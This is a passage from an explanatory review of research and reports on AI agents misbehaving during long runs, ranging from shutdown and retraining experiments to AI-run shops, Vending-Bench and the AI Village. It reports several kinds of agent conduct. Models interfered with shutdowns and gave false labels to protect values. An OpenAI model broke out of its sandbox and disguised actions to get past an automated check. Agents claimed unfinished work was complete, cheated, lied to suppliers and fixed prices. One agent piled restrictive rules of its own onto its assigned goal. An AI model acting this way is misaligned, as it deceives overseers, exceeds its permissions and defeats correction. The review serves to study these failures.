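Agents have also interfered with plans to shut down or change other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with another AI but never asked it to protect that AI. All eight protected the other AI in some runs, at rates of up to 99%. They did so more when the other AI had been cooperative. Models also protected themselves more when another AI was present.

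According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models inflated a poorly performing AI's scores, which kept it above the threshold for shutdown. Others interfered with shutdown mechanisms or tried to copy a model elsewhere. The reported 99% figure is a maximum, not an average. Describing a relationship with another AI and then threatening that AI may also have suggested to the models that they were expected to intervene (a "Chekhov's gun" effect).

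In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, an AI company planned to alter a model in a way that the agent believed would stop the model from withdrawing its consent. The agent had already objected, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one run, and the other ten models never interfered secretly. Many of the models intervened without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often, in 13 of 20 runs.

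The researchers had adjusted the scenario to find failures, especially in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results can't be used to rank the models fairly. Each model had only 20 runs, so one that never interfered secretly in those runs could still have a true rate of secret interference of up to about 16% in this scenario. The agent also started with a record of its own objections, and it may have acted to stay consistent with them, as the stock-trading agents did with their past decisions.

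Lynch and colleagues ran a cleaner test with models that labelled transcripts. In each transcript, a Claude model had refused an order, such as one to help with mass surveillance, on ethical grounds. The labelling model had to say whether the Claude model had followed the order, so the correct answer was always no. The researchers varied only the sentence about how the label would be used.

When told that a truthful label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label 85.6% of the time. When told the opposite, it did so 16.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. Models from other developers gave false labels much less often, but the refusals came from a Claude model and reflected values that Claude models acting as judges may be especially inclined to defend.

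A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's false labels to 6.7%, and the model often declined to answer instead. When the researchers kept the original definition but added an option to decline, the Claude judges mostly used it. Even with that option, Sonnet 4.6 gave false labels 26.7% of the time, so the lack of an honest alternative explains much but not all of the false labelling.

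### Survival, stories or the task

Plain task completion fits the maths experiments best and the blackmail experiments less well. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that models blackmailed people even when their replacement had the same goals. A model that cared only about getting the work done should have let its successor do it, unless it thought its instructions required it to do the work itself.

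A learned drive to continue would explain this. To look for one, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the same performance figures in two roles. In one, it is the system that a company may replace. In the other, it is the proposed replacement. Over N cases, the self-preservation rate is

SPR = (cases in which it favours keeping the old system as the old system, and replacing it as the new one) / N

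A model that always prefers the existing system scores zero, so caution about change doesn't count as bias. The bias was strongest when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2%. But a model may also argue for whichever system it is playing because it treats this as part of the role, as a lawyer argues for a client.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for a survival motive in the blackmail scenario. They took 20 reasoning transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four models, removed individual sentences and had the model continue 100 times from each point. Sentences about survival were easy to eliminate, and removing them barely changed the outcome. The effect was a KL divergence of at most about 0.003, which for two outcomes is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a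 larger effect.

This suggests that the models' statements about survival were mostly justifications for a decision with other causes. It doesn't rule out a survival drive, because the threat of replacement stayed in the prompt and a drive could affect the models without appearing in their written reasoning.

Anthropic favours the explanation that the models were imitating stories. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's safety training covered so few agentic situations that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

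Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it thought the situation was real than when it thought it was fictional. This seems to count against the explanation that the model was only acting out a story, but doesn't rule it out, because a model can imitate a character who believes the danger is real. Even if the model was only imitating, that would not comfort the person receiving the threat.

None of these explanations fits the false labels well. Labelling falsely would have done little to help the judges survive, and their task was to label honestly. Their reasoning was mostly about the value of refusing harmful orders, which they had probably learned in training. In that case, training affected their behaviour but didn't teach them to defend that value only by honest means.

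### What developers have changed

Anthropic has since reduced blackmail in its original tests to almost zero through broader training. Operators can take two simpler steps. They can state in advance that a shutdown order takes priority over unfinished work, and they can give agents an honest way to object or decline.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models when it retires them and record their preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. One of its reasons was how Claude models had behaved in tests when they faced replacement.

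A model that knows about this promise to keep its weights has less reason to treat retirement as permanent deletion. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more often when told they would never run again. If that reflects a real wish to continue, keeping the weights could reduce resistance. It would do little for a model that ignores a shutdown warning because it is trying to finish a set of maths problems.

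## What happened when agents ran for days, weeks and months

Most of the experiments so far changed one condition at a time, such as the length of the context or the notes in an agent's memory. An agent that runs a shop for six months may have a crowded context, old notes, other agents to deal with and real money to spend, and nobody can rerun the six months with one of these removed. Timing and comparisons between models still give some evidence about causes. The length of the run can't explain a mistake in the first week, and if a newer model doesn't make the same mistake in the same job, the job alone didn't cause it.

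### OpenAI's model for very long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, it also acted against instructions in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access to it.

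In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its training method. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

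In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When an automated check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check. It was open about this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that a run can lead to an outcome nobody would approve even when each step looks acceptable.

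As with overnight loops, persistence makes such breaches more likely even if each attempt is no more dangerous. If each attempt to get around a barrier had an independent 1% chance of working, an agent that stopped after five attempts would get through about 5% of the time, and one that made 200 attempts would get through about 87% of the time. The GitHub case fits this explanation better than the idea that restraint weakens over days, because the model needed only an hour.

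OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. When it trained the model to remember them, the model followed them for longer. This is direct evidence from real work that run length matters and that training can help. But OpenAI published no failure rates, so we can't tell how large either effect was.

The company also built a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions, and can pause the session and ask the user to review it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed incidents was of low severity partly through luck. The model's commands were hanging, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, and the attempt failed only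 because that command timed out too.

OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

### Unfinished work presented as finished

OpenAI's model tried too hard, but agents on large tasks can also stop too soon. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that agents left alone with difficult work often skip parts of it, say it is complete, and sometimes cheat. Most of the evidence is Greenblatt's own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

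In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that its tasks could overlap and be interrupted. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed, since the code they checked hadn't changed. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it immediately admitted it hadn't.

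Premature stopping usually happened late in the context. Opus 4.5 had a 200,000-token context window and often declared itself finished just before filling it. Greenblatt suspects that running out of context was risky in training, so the model learned to finish first. That explanation works less well for Opus 4.6, which had a million-token window but tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. The amount of work already done may also matter.

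Greenblatt tried to keep the agent from stopping early by requiring it to go through a checklist and state that it had done so before it could exit. The agent sometimes made this statement falsely. Having a second agent review the work helped, but the first agent's flattering write-ups often misled the reviewer. In another project, several agents worked separately on raising the same score, and one of them cheated. The agent that merged their work didn't mention the cheating, but acknowledged it immediately when Greenblatt asked.

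Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5 but cheated more. Greenblatt had moved on to harder tasks at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, which makes the two models harder to compare. In April, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone, on tasks equally hard for the models available by then. Greenblatt was less hopeful about work that even experts struggle to judge.

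Greenblatt also warns that this kind of use is unusual. The tasks were often very large or hard to check, and many ran in a scaffold that managed several agents without supervision. Greenblatt expects far fewer problems when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary programming.

This pattern fits the critics' argument, but it also fits other explanations, because the unusual tasks were also harder. Greenblatt mainly blames reinforcement learning in which graders rewarded work that only looked good. If that is right, the agents learned the fault in training and carried it into use, and training them on more long tasks with the same weak graders could make it worse.

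### The shop in Anthropic's office

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost.

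In the second phase, the shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and opened branches in New York and London. By December 2025 the shop rarely had a week with a loss. The agent now had a customer database, could see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considers the required research one of the most effective changes. Anthropic had not trained a model specifically to run a shop, so the agent got much better at an unfamiliar job through general improvements in the model and a better scaffold.

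Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive turned down over 100 requests to be lenient with customers, but it approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it shared many of the same weaknesses.

The two agents sometimes chatted all night. In one exchange they congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence" after nearly 13 hours. Contact with another agent seems to have been the main cause, since copies of Claude Opus 4 had drifted into similar language within 30 turns when Anthropic had them talk to each other. Firmer prompts eventually stopped this behavior.

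Better models and tools didn't stop people from manipulating the AI shopkeeper. It was ready to agree on a price for a large delivery of onions months in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Both mistakes could have happened in a short run. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice, even when that was bad for the shop.

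Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the agents in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the shop started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters had persuaded the agent to give away its whole stock. The reporters were deliberately attacking the agent, so the test is weak evidence of how it would treat ordinary customers.

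### A store and a café

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs moved from vending machines to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. The company opened Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders within the first two weeks.

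More serious problems also appeared early. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that by April 10 Luna had made false statements about its actions, watched its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

Another mistake had more to do with memory. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. Until then, how the worker was treated depended on what happened to be in Luna's context, which could be unfair to staff even if every rule were reasonable.

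Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona used Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. Mona arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed these orders on Mona's limited context window, because Mona forgot orders once they dropped out of it.

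Mona seems to have lacked a practical understanding of kitchens from the start, so forgetting can't explain all of its bad orders. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week, although the café had no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

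Mona also signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that after someone told Mona to stop, it signed with a different colleague's name. Mona may have lost the instruction, in which case a permanent list of rules would help, or taken it to cover only the first colleague, which would call for a more broadly worded rule.

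Neither business had become profitable by its latest published account. According to Slashdot, a reporter who visited Andon Market in September found no customers. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Losing money isn't misconduct, and without a similar café under a human manager to compare, we can't tell how much of the loss is due to Mona.

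### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run of the current version covers a simulated year, and the agent must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

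*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in each run but can see only about 69,000 at a time. That is enough to fill its context roughly 900 to 1,400 times, so the model has to rely on notes and reminders for almost everything that happened earlier.

Some early models broke down completely. In one run, a Claude model treated the vending machine's $2 daily fee as a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI. The best recent models keep the simulated business going for the whole year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led an earlier ranking with an average final balance of $7,204. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 held the record with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

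As the models became more competent, dishonesty became the bigger concern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had behaved similarly, while Opus 4.8 had largely stopped. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5, the newest of these models, also invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refund requests.

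NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that, in other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. The fault also took several forms, which is stronger evidence that it returned.

An agent could lie to a supplier in its first negotiation, so the task is a likelier cause than the length of the run. The task rewards making money and includes rivals to exploit. A model may also think that harm in a simulation doesn't count, as Anthropic's models did in some hacking exercises. But Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then fixed prices anyway, calling it market stabilisation, so that belief doesn't explain its behaviour well.

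The agents that ran real shops and those that ran simulated ones had nearly opposite faults. The agent in Anthropic's office gave too much away to people who asked nicely, while Fable 5 and Opus 5 cheated simulated suppliers and customers to earn more. The models were different, and the office agent's customers were staff having fun. A high score in the simulation is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would treat real customers, or how they would treat it.

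### The AI Village

The longest-running public experiment with many agents is the AI Village, which started in April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and persistent memory, and all of them share a group chat. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models worked on 16 goals that year, and that each goal lasted 20 to 80 hours. The agents worked for a few hours each weekday, so their months of work were made up of many short sessions connected by memory.

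With people helping in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park. After the organisers closed the chat to people, the agents sold $200 of merchandise and recruited 39 participants for an experiment, though they forgot to include a control group.

Money raised is a poor measure of progress because it depends so much on human help. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot), one of the agents, posted that a new fundraiser in spring 2026 had raised $65 from two donors.

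Some of the worst failures came from agents interacting with each other. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people for the event, and the other agents believed it and lost more than eight hours as a result. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that once other agents write a false claim into their own documents and base decisions on it, correcting the agent that started it is no longer enough to remove the error.

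Tekofsky's team also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. They found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700 summaries, in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so. False claims without stated intent were much more common in some tasks. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and others, and most of the emails included invented partnerships or successes. Monitoring only for stated intent would have missed most of these false claims.

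New models keep joining the Village, so it gives some evidence about whether they repeat earlier models' faults. The table combines Tekofsky's observations with later ones from *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, which the Village's researchers published after OpenAI's August 2026 report.

| Fault | Earlier agents | Later agents |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning the assigned goal | o3 and GPT-5 worked on spreadsheets for weeks | GPT-5.2 did not, but in January 2026 the GPT agents left an election to run its infrastructure |
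| Giving up in despair | Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help | Gemini 3 Pro kept going without expressing distress |
| Cheating | o3 cheated on a personality test | GPT-5.5 cheated at Wordle |
| Unwanted emails | Claude agents contacted strangers with invented claims | GPT-5.6 agents limited their own messages more strictly than their prompts did |

The last row shows a new fault replacing an old one. After the spam, the organisers told the agents not to contact people uninvited. One GPT-5.6 agent then filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, although its goal was to reach out to other AI agents. Liang and colleagues found that agents often recorded a narrow permission as a general one in their notes. This agent seems to have done the same with a prohibition.

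Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case of a fault that grew over time. In 2025 it spent two weeks believing it was trapped, when it was only clicking in the wrong places. Tekofsky thinks its memory made this worse, because Gemini had recorded earlier errors as bugs and came to expect more of them. By mid-2026 it had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" with supposed proof of an intelligent enemy in its computer, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*.

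The organisers then asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that Gemini ran some basic network tests that disproved its theory, withdrew the theory, and was working again the same afternoon. Gemini had held the belief for weeks, but it still responded to evidence once others got it to look. Communication between agents had spread o3's false contact list, but in this case it corrected a false belief.

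The Village runs only one copy of each model, with one memory, so we can't tell whether another Gemini 2.5 Pro would have behaved the same way. Running several copies from the same starting point would separate the model's habits from the effects of what one agent happened to write in its notes.

Impossible tasks don't always make agents reckless. The Village's researchers gave agents goals such as reducing global poverty, and none resorted to desperate measures. The researchers suggest that this is because nobody rewards the agents for success. It may also be that the agents could make some progress on poverty, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks with a definite answer they couldn't find. The Village agents also had an address to write to for help.

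### Runs that nobody writes about

All of these reports over-represent runs in which something went wrong. Andon Labs designed the café to reveal failures, and OpenAI described its model because the failures were new. By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had mostly stopped trying to trick the shopkeeper, and the company said that having an AI-run business in the office had become "surprisingly normal". It then brought in the reporters to find more problems. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines, over 500 users and more than $14,000 in sales, but hardly any of those sales were written about.

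Suppose 2% of 1,000 long runs go badly wrong, and people publish accounts of half of those failures but only one in 200 of the successes. The published cases would then include 10 failures and about 5 successes, so about two-thirds of them would be failures.

Other failures never reach the public because nobody notices them or a company keeps them private. Greenblatt's agents presented unfinished work as finished, and a busier user might have accepted it. Greenblatt also found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved much worse than Anthropic's published assessments had suggested. A developer could better estimate how often agents fail by having people check the work itself in randomly chosen long runs, even when the user was satisfied.

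## Whether training in many environments closes the gap

When an agent's long run goes wrong, the developer can build training environments around the failure. OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions for longer, and Anthropic found less biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5 that had extra practice with limits. The critics' second premise is that training covers unfamiliar situations thinly and will continue to. Coverage was thin in Claude 4's safety training, but the prediction that it will stay thin is less certain, because developers can now generate thousands of environments.

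### Why variety could be enough

An agent may not need to practise every situation. If it has learned in fifty different systems to check who owns a file before deleting it, it will probably check in the fifty-first too. On this view, developers need enough variety to teach general good conduct, and a way to find the situations where the agent still fails and add them to training.

Training in varied environments helps by exposing wrong lessons an agent has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. If the designers had moved the coin around, running right would no longer have reliably earned the reward.

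Suppose a wrong lesson leads to the same actions as the right one in a share a of environments. If a developer picks n environments at random, the chance that none of them exposes the wrong lesson is

a^n

If a lesson goes wrong in 1% of environments, the chance that training never exposes the fault is 37% with 100 randomly chosen environments and about 0.004% with 1,000. If it goes wrong in only one environment in 10,000, the chance is still 90% with 1,000. Training in varied environments therefore exposes common faults quickly but can miss those that appear only in rare circumstances, which are the ones the critics worry about. And if every training environment is a sandbox, adding more will not expose a lesson that goes wrong only outside sandboxes.

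The number of possible combinations is less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose again that contexts vary in 20 features, each with two equally common settings, which gives over a million combinations. A set of 100 randomly built environments would almost certainly include every pair of settings, and would have about a 98.5% chance of including every set of three. It would have only a 9% chance of including a particular combination of ten. So the number of combinations matters mainly if an agent's conduct depends on many features at once, or if some features almost never vary in training.

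*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have increased the number of tasks and environments while often keeping a single scaffold, the software that surrounds the model. An agent trained that way has had no practice in keeping its habits when that software changes.

### More environments, better results on unfamiliar tools

Several groups have tested whether training a model in more environments improves its performance in ones it never trained in. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on progressively larger collections of environments with reasoning problems and tested them on 50 others. All four did better as the collection grew. More practice in the same environments was not enough, even though a single environment could generate unlimited problems.

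The same seems to hold for tools. In *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, agents built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, using data from the web and descriptions of real services. As the number of environments rose from zero to 1,978, a model's average score across four areas of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. The system also looks for an agent's weak spots and generates new tasks aimed at them, which feeds failures back into training on a small scale.

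*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, but on weaker evidence. Going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second added 10, so a smaller gain from the second would be expected even without diminishing returns.

In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) separately varied the numbers of tools, tasks and databases used in training. They trained 849 models of four sizes, using 458,752 generated tasks. Adding tasks was worthwhile when there was little data, but as the amount grew, adding new tools and databases became more effective than adding tasks. A developer with a large budget therefore has a practical reason, apart from safety, to broaden training.

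These results count against the idea that agents learn only what they practised. But the tests of generalisation are narrow. *EnvScaler* (2026) used 140 environments to train agents by example, then tested them on three benchmarks with 8, 2 and 4 environments. *EnvFactory* and *Agent-World* used versions of some of the same benchmarks. Tests in 14 environments can show that an agent copes with new tools, but they can't represent everything customers will connect it to.

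The benchmarks also mainly measure whether an agent completes the task. An agent can become better at using an unfamiliar payment system without becoming more careful about whose money it spends. Evidence about conduct has to come from experiments on safety training.

### How Anthropic reduced blackmail

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) provides some of the critics' best evidence. A model that had learned to reward-hack in coding environments also began to misbehave in other ways. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have missed the problem. However, more varied safety training was among the remedies that worked.

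Kutasov and colleagues explained Claude 4's behaviour in the blackmail tests in a similar way. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. That training used chats without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used models in chat. One reason to blame the gap is that the model's behaviour improved further during reinforcement learning, whereas rewarding misconduct should have made it worse.

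They then tried several ways of filling the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
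| Similar scenarios, in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because about 10,000 examples of a model resisting nearly the same temptation barely helped, so coverage alone did not fix the problem. The examples helped much more when the researchers had the model write them under extra instructions to think about its values, then removed those instructions before training.

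In one of the advice chats, a security engineer at a power company asks whether to let automatic defences act more often without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number and explains what the engineer should find out first. Most of the training's benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no added training.

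The model trained on these chats also did better in a broader automated assessment of misconduct than the models trained on the imitation tests. This is fairly strong evidence that an agent can learn general good conduct from situations quite unlike the ones it will meet. It supports the optimists' claim that developers don't need to cover every case, but gives less support to the idea that any large and varied collection of training situations is enough.

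Variety did help on its own in another experiment. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to their ordinary harmlessness chats, leaving the users' messages unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, yet the model improved faster on the three tests, by a small but significant amount. Merely including tool descriptions in safety training seems to have made it generalize better to agentic work.

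In further experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning, but that stage used environments meant to teach harmlessness, so the result doesn't show whether they would survive months of training on coding tasks that reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they aren't claiming that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward-hack in environments that encourage it.

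Anthropic applied these methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 on, but one of those models, Opus 4.7, still took user data from a real company during a misconfigured hacking exercise.

### Why the gap could keep reopening

Developers train on new situations only after they learn about them, and meanwhile customers find new uses. Suppose a developer's training mix matches the mix of real use from L months earlier, and one kind of use doubles its share every d months. The ratio between its share of use and its share of training is then

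w = 2^(L/d)

With a delay of six months and a share that doubles every three months, the ratio is 4. That is much less alarming than the ratio of 100 in the earlier example of long unattended runs. Growth must eventually slow, because no share can double forever, and as it does the ratio falls towards 1. So the gap should be temporary for any single kind of context.

The moving-target argument holds only if new kinds of context keep arriving. This seems likely while the length of the tasks that agents can finish doubles every few months, because agents that can run a project for a week will get jobs that nobody gave to agents that could work for only an hour. During the first L months of a new use, its share of training is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the agent can rely only on its general good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues add that the environments developers use to build skill are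 multiplying and changing quickly, so older safety data may become less effective.

Anthropic's summer 2026 follow-up to the blackmail experiments is consistent with this. The company had made substantial progress on the original tests, but the researchers then found agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was acting on their behalf. They had searched widely for such failures, so finding four new kinds doesn't mean misconduct was as common as before.

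Developers also have to notice failures before they can feed them back into training. Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misconduct as severe as what happened in its four hacking incidents. It has since added a test with a misconfigured exercise that the model can't solve within the permitted scope. That should help with the next misconfigured exercise, but the company learned it needed this test only after real break-ins.

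Once a developer has identified a failure, removing it may come to take little effort. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that worked on ten known failures, and presents the results as an early sign that such work could soon be practical. The study did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

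Long runs are also hard to cover because they take so much agent time. With 64 attempts at each task, a ten-hour task uses 640 hours of agent time and a ten-minute task uses about 11. That means 64,000 hours is enough for 100 different ten-hour tasks or 6,000 ten-minute ones, so training will tend to include much less variety among long runs than among short ones.

Published research on generalisation mostly avoids this expense. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), which used five environments including a web shop and a simulated household, limited test runs to 20 turns. *EnvScaler* trained on examples of at most 32,000 tokens. Commercial developers certainly train on longer runs and have good reason to, since customers will pay for agents that can finish long jobs. But customers pay for the finished work, so developers may give less attention to whether the agent shows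 restraint along the way.

### Environments that teach bad habits

Adding environments helps only if they reward the right behavior. Some filters that make training more efficient may also remove useful lessons. *EnvScaler*, for instance, used a model to discard example runs that the model judged impossible to complete. This makes sense for teaching skill, but an agent that never sees an impossible task gets no practice in saying that a task can't be done, and may invent an answer, as Lv and colleagues' map agent did.

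Automatically built environments can also be faulty. *Agent-World* kept a tool if it passed more than half of its automated tests, so some of the tools it kept may have failed nearly half. An agent wrote both the tools and the tests, and either could be wrong. A few broken tools might even be good practice for the real world, provided the scoring rewards an agent for reporting the fault.

The greater danger is a scoring rule that rewards cheating. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four flawed training scenarios. In one, models had to submit code in a file that also contained a field for their score, and they learned to change the score instead of solving the task. In all four, models consistently learned to exploit the flaw without being told to.

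Such habits can carry over to other situations, just as good ones can. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, researchers trained models on examples of trivial cheating in single replies. The models then cheated to win a chess game that lasted many turns, and sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

In a much larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations of the summer's hacking incidents, the resulting model attacked outsiders' systems to get a better score, in one case after describing those systems as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

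Qi and colleagues chose the environments for their flaws, so the result shows what could happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking, not that ordinary training produces such a model. Still, Anthropic's spring review flagged over 10% of its training environments for various problems. If 10% of a developer's 2,000 environments had faults, 200 would be faulty. Many of those faults would be harmless, and training in the sound environments would discourage reward hacking, but the number of flaws grows with the number of environments unless quality improves too.

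The model also appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader to satisfy. As in *Natural emergent misalignment*, its conduct looked fine in one type of test and failed in another. The model attacked other systems because of what training had taught it, which is a different cause from the one the critics emphasise. Adding more environments with the same flaws would have made the problem worse.

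### What Gray Swan's cheating rates show

Models from different developers behave very differently, as we would expect if training mattered a great deal. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

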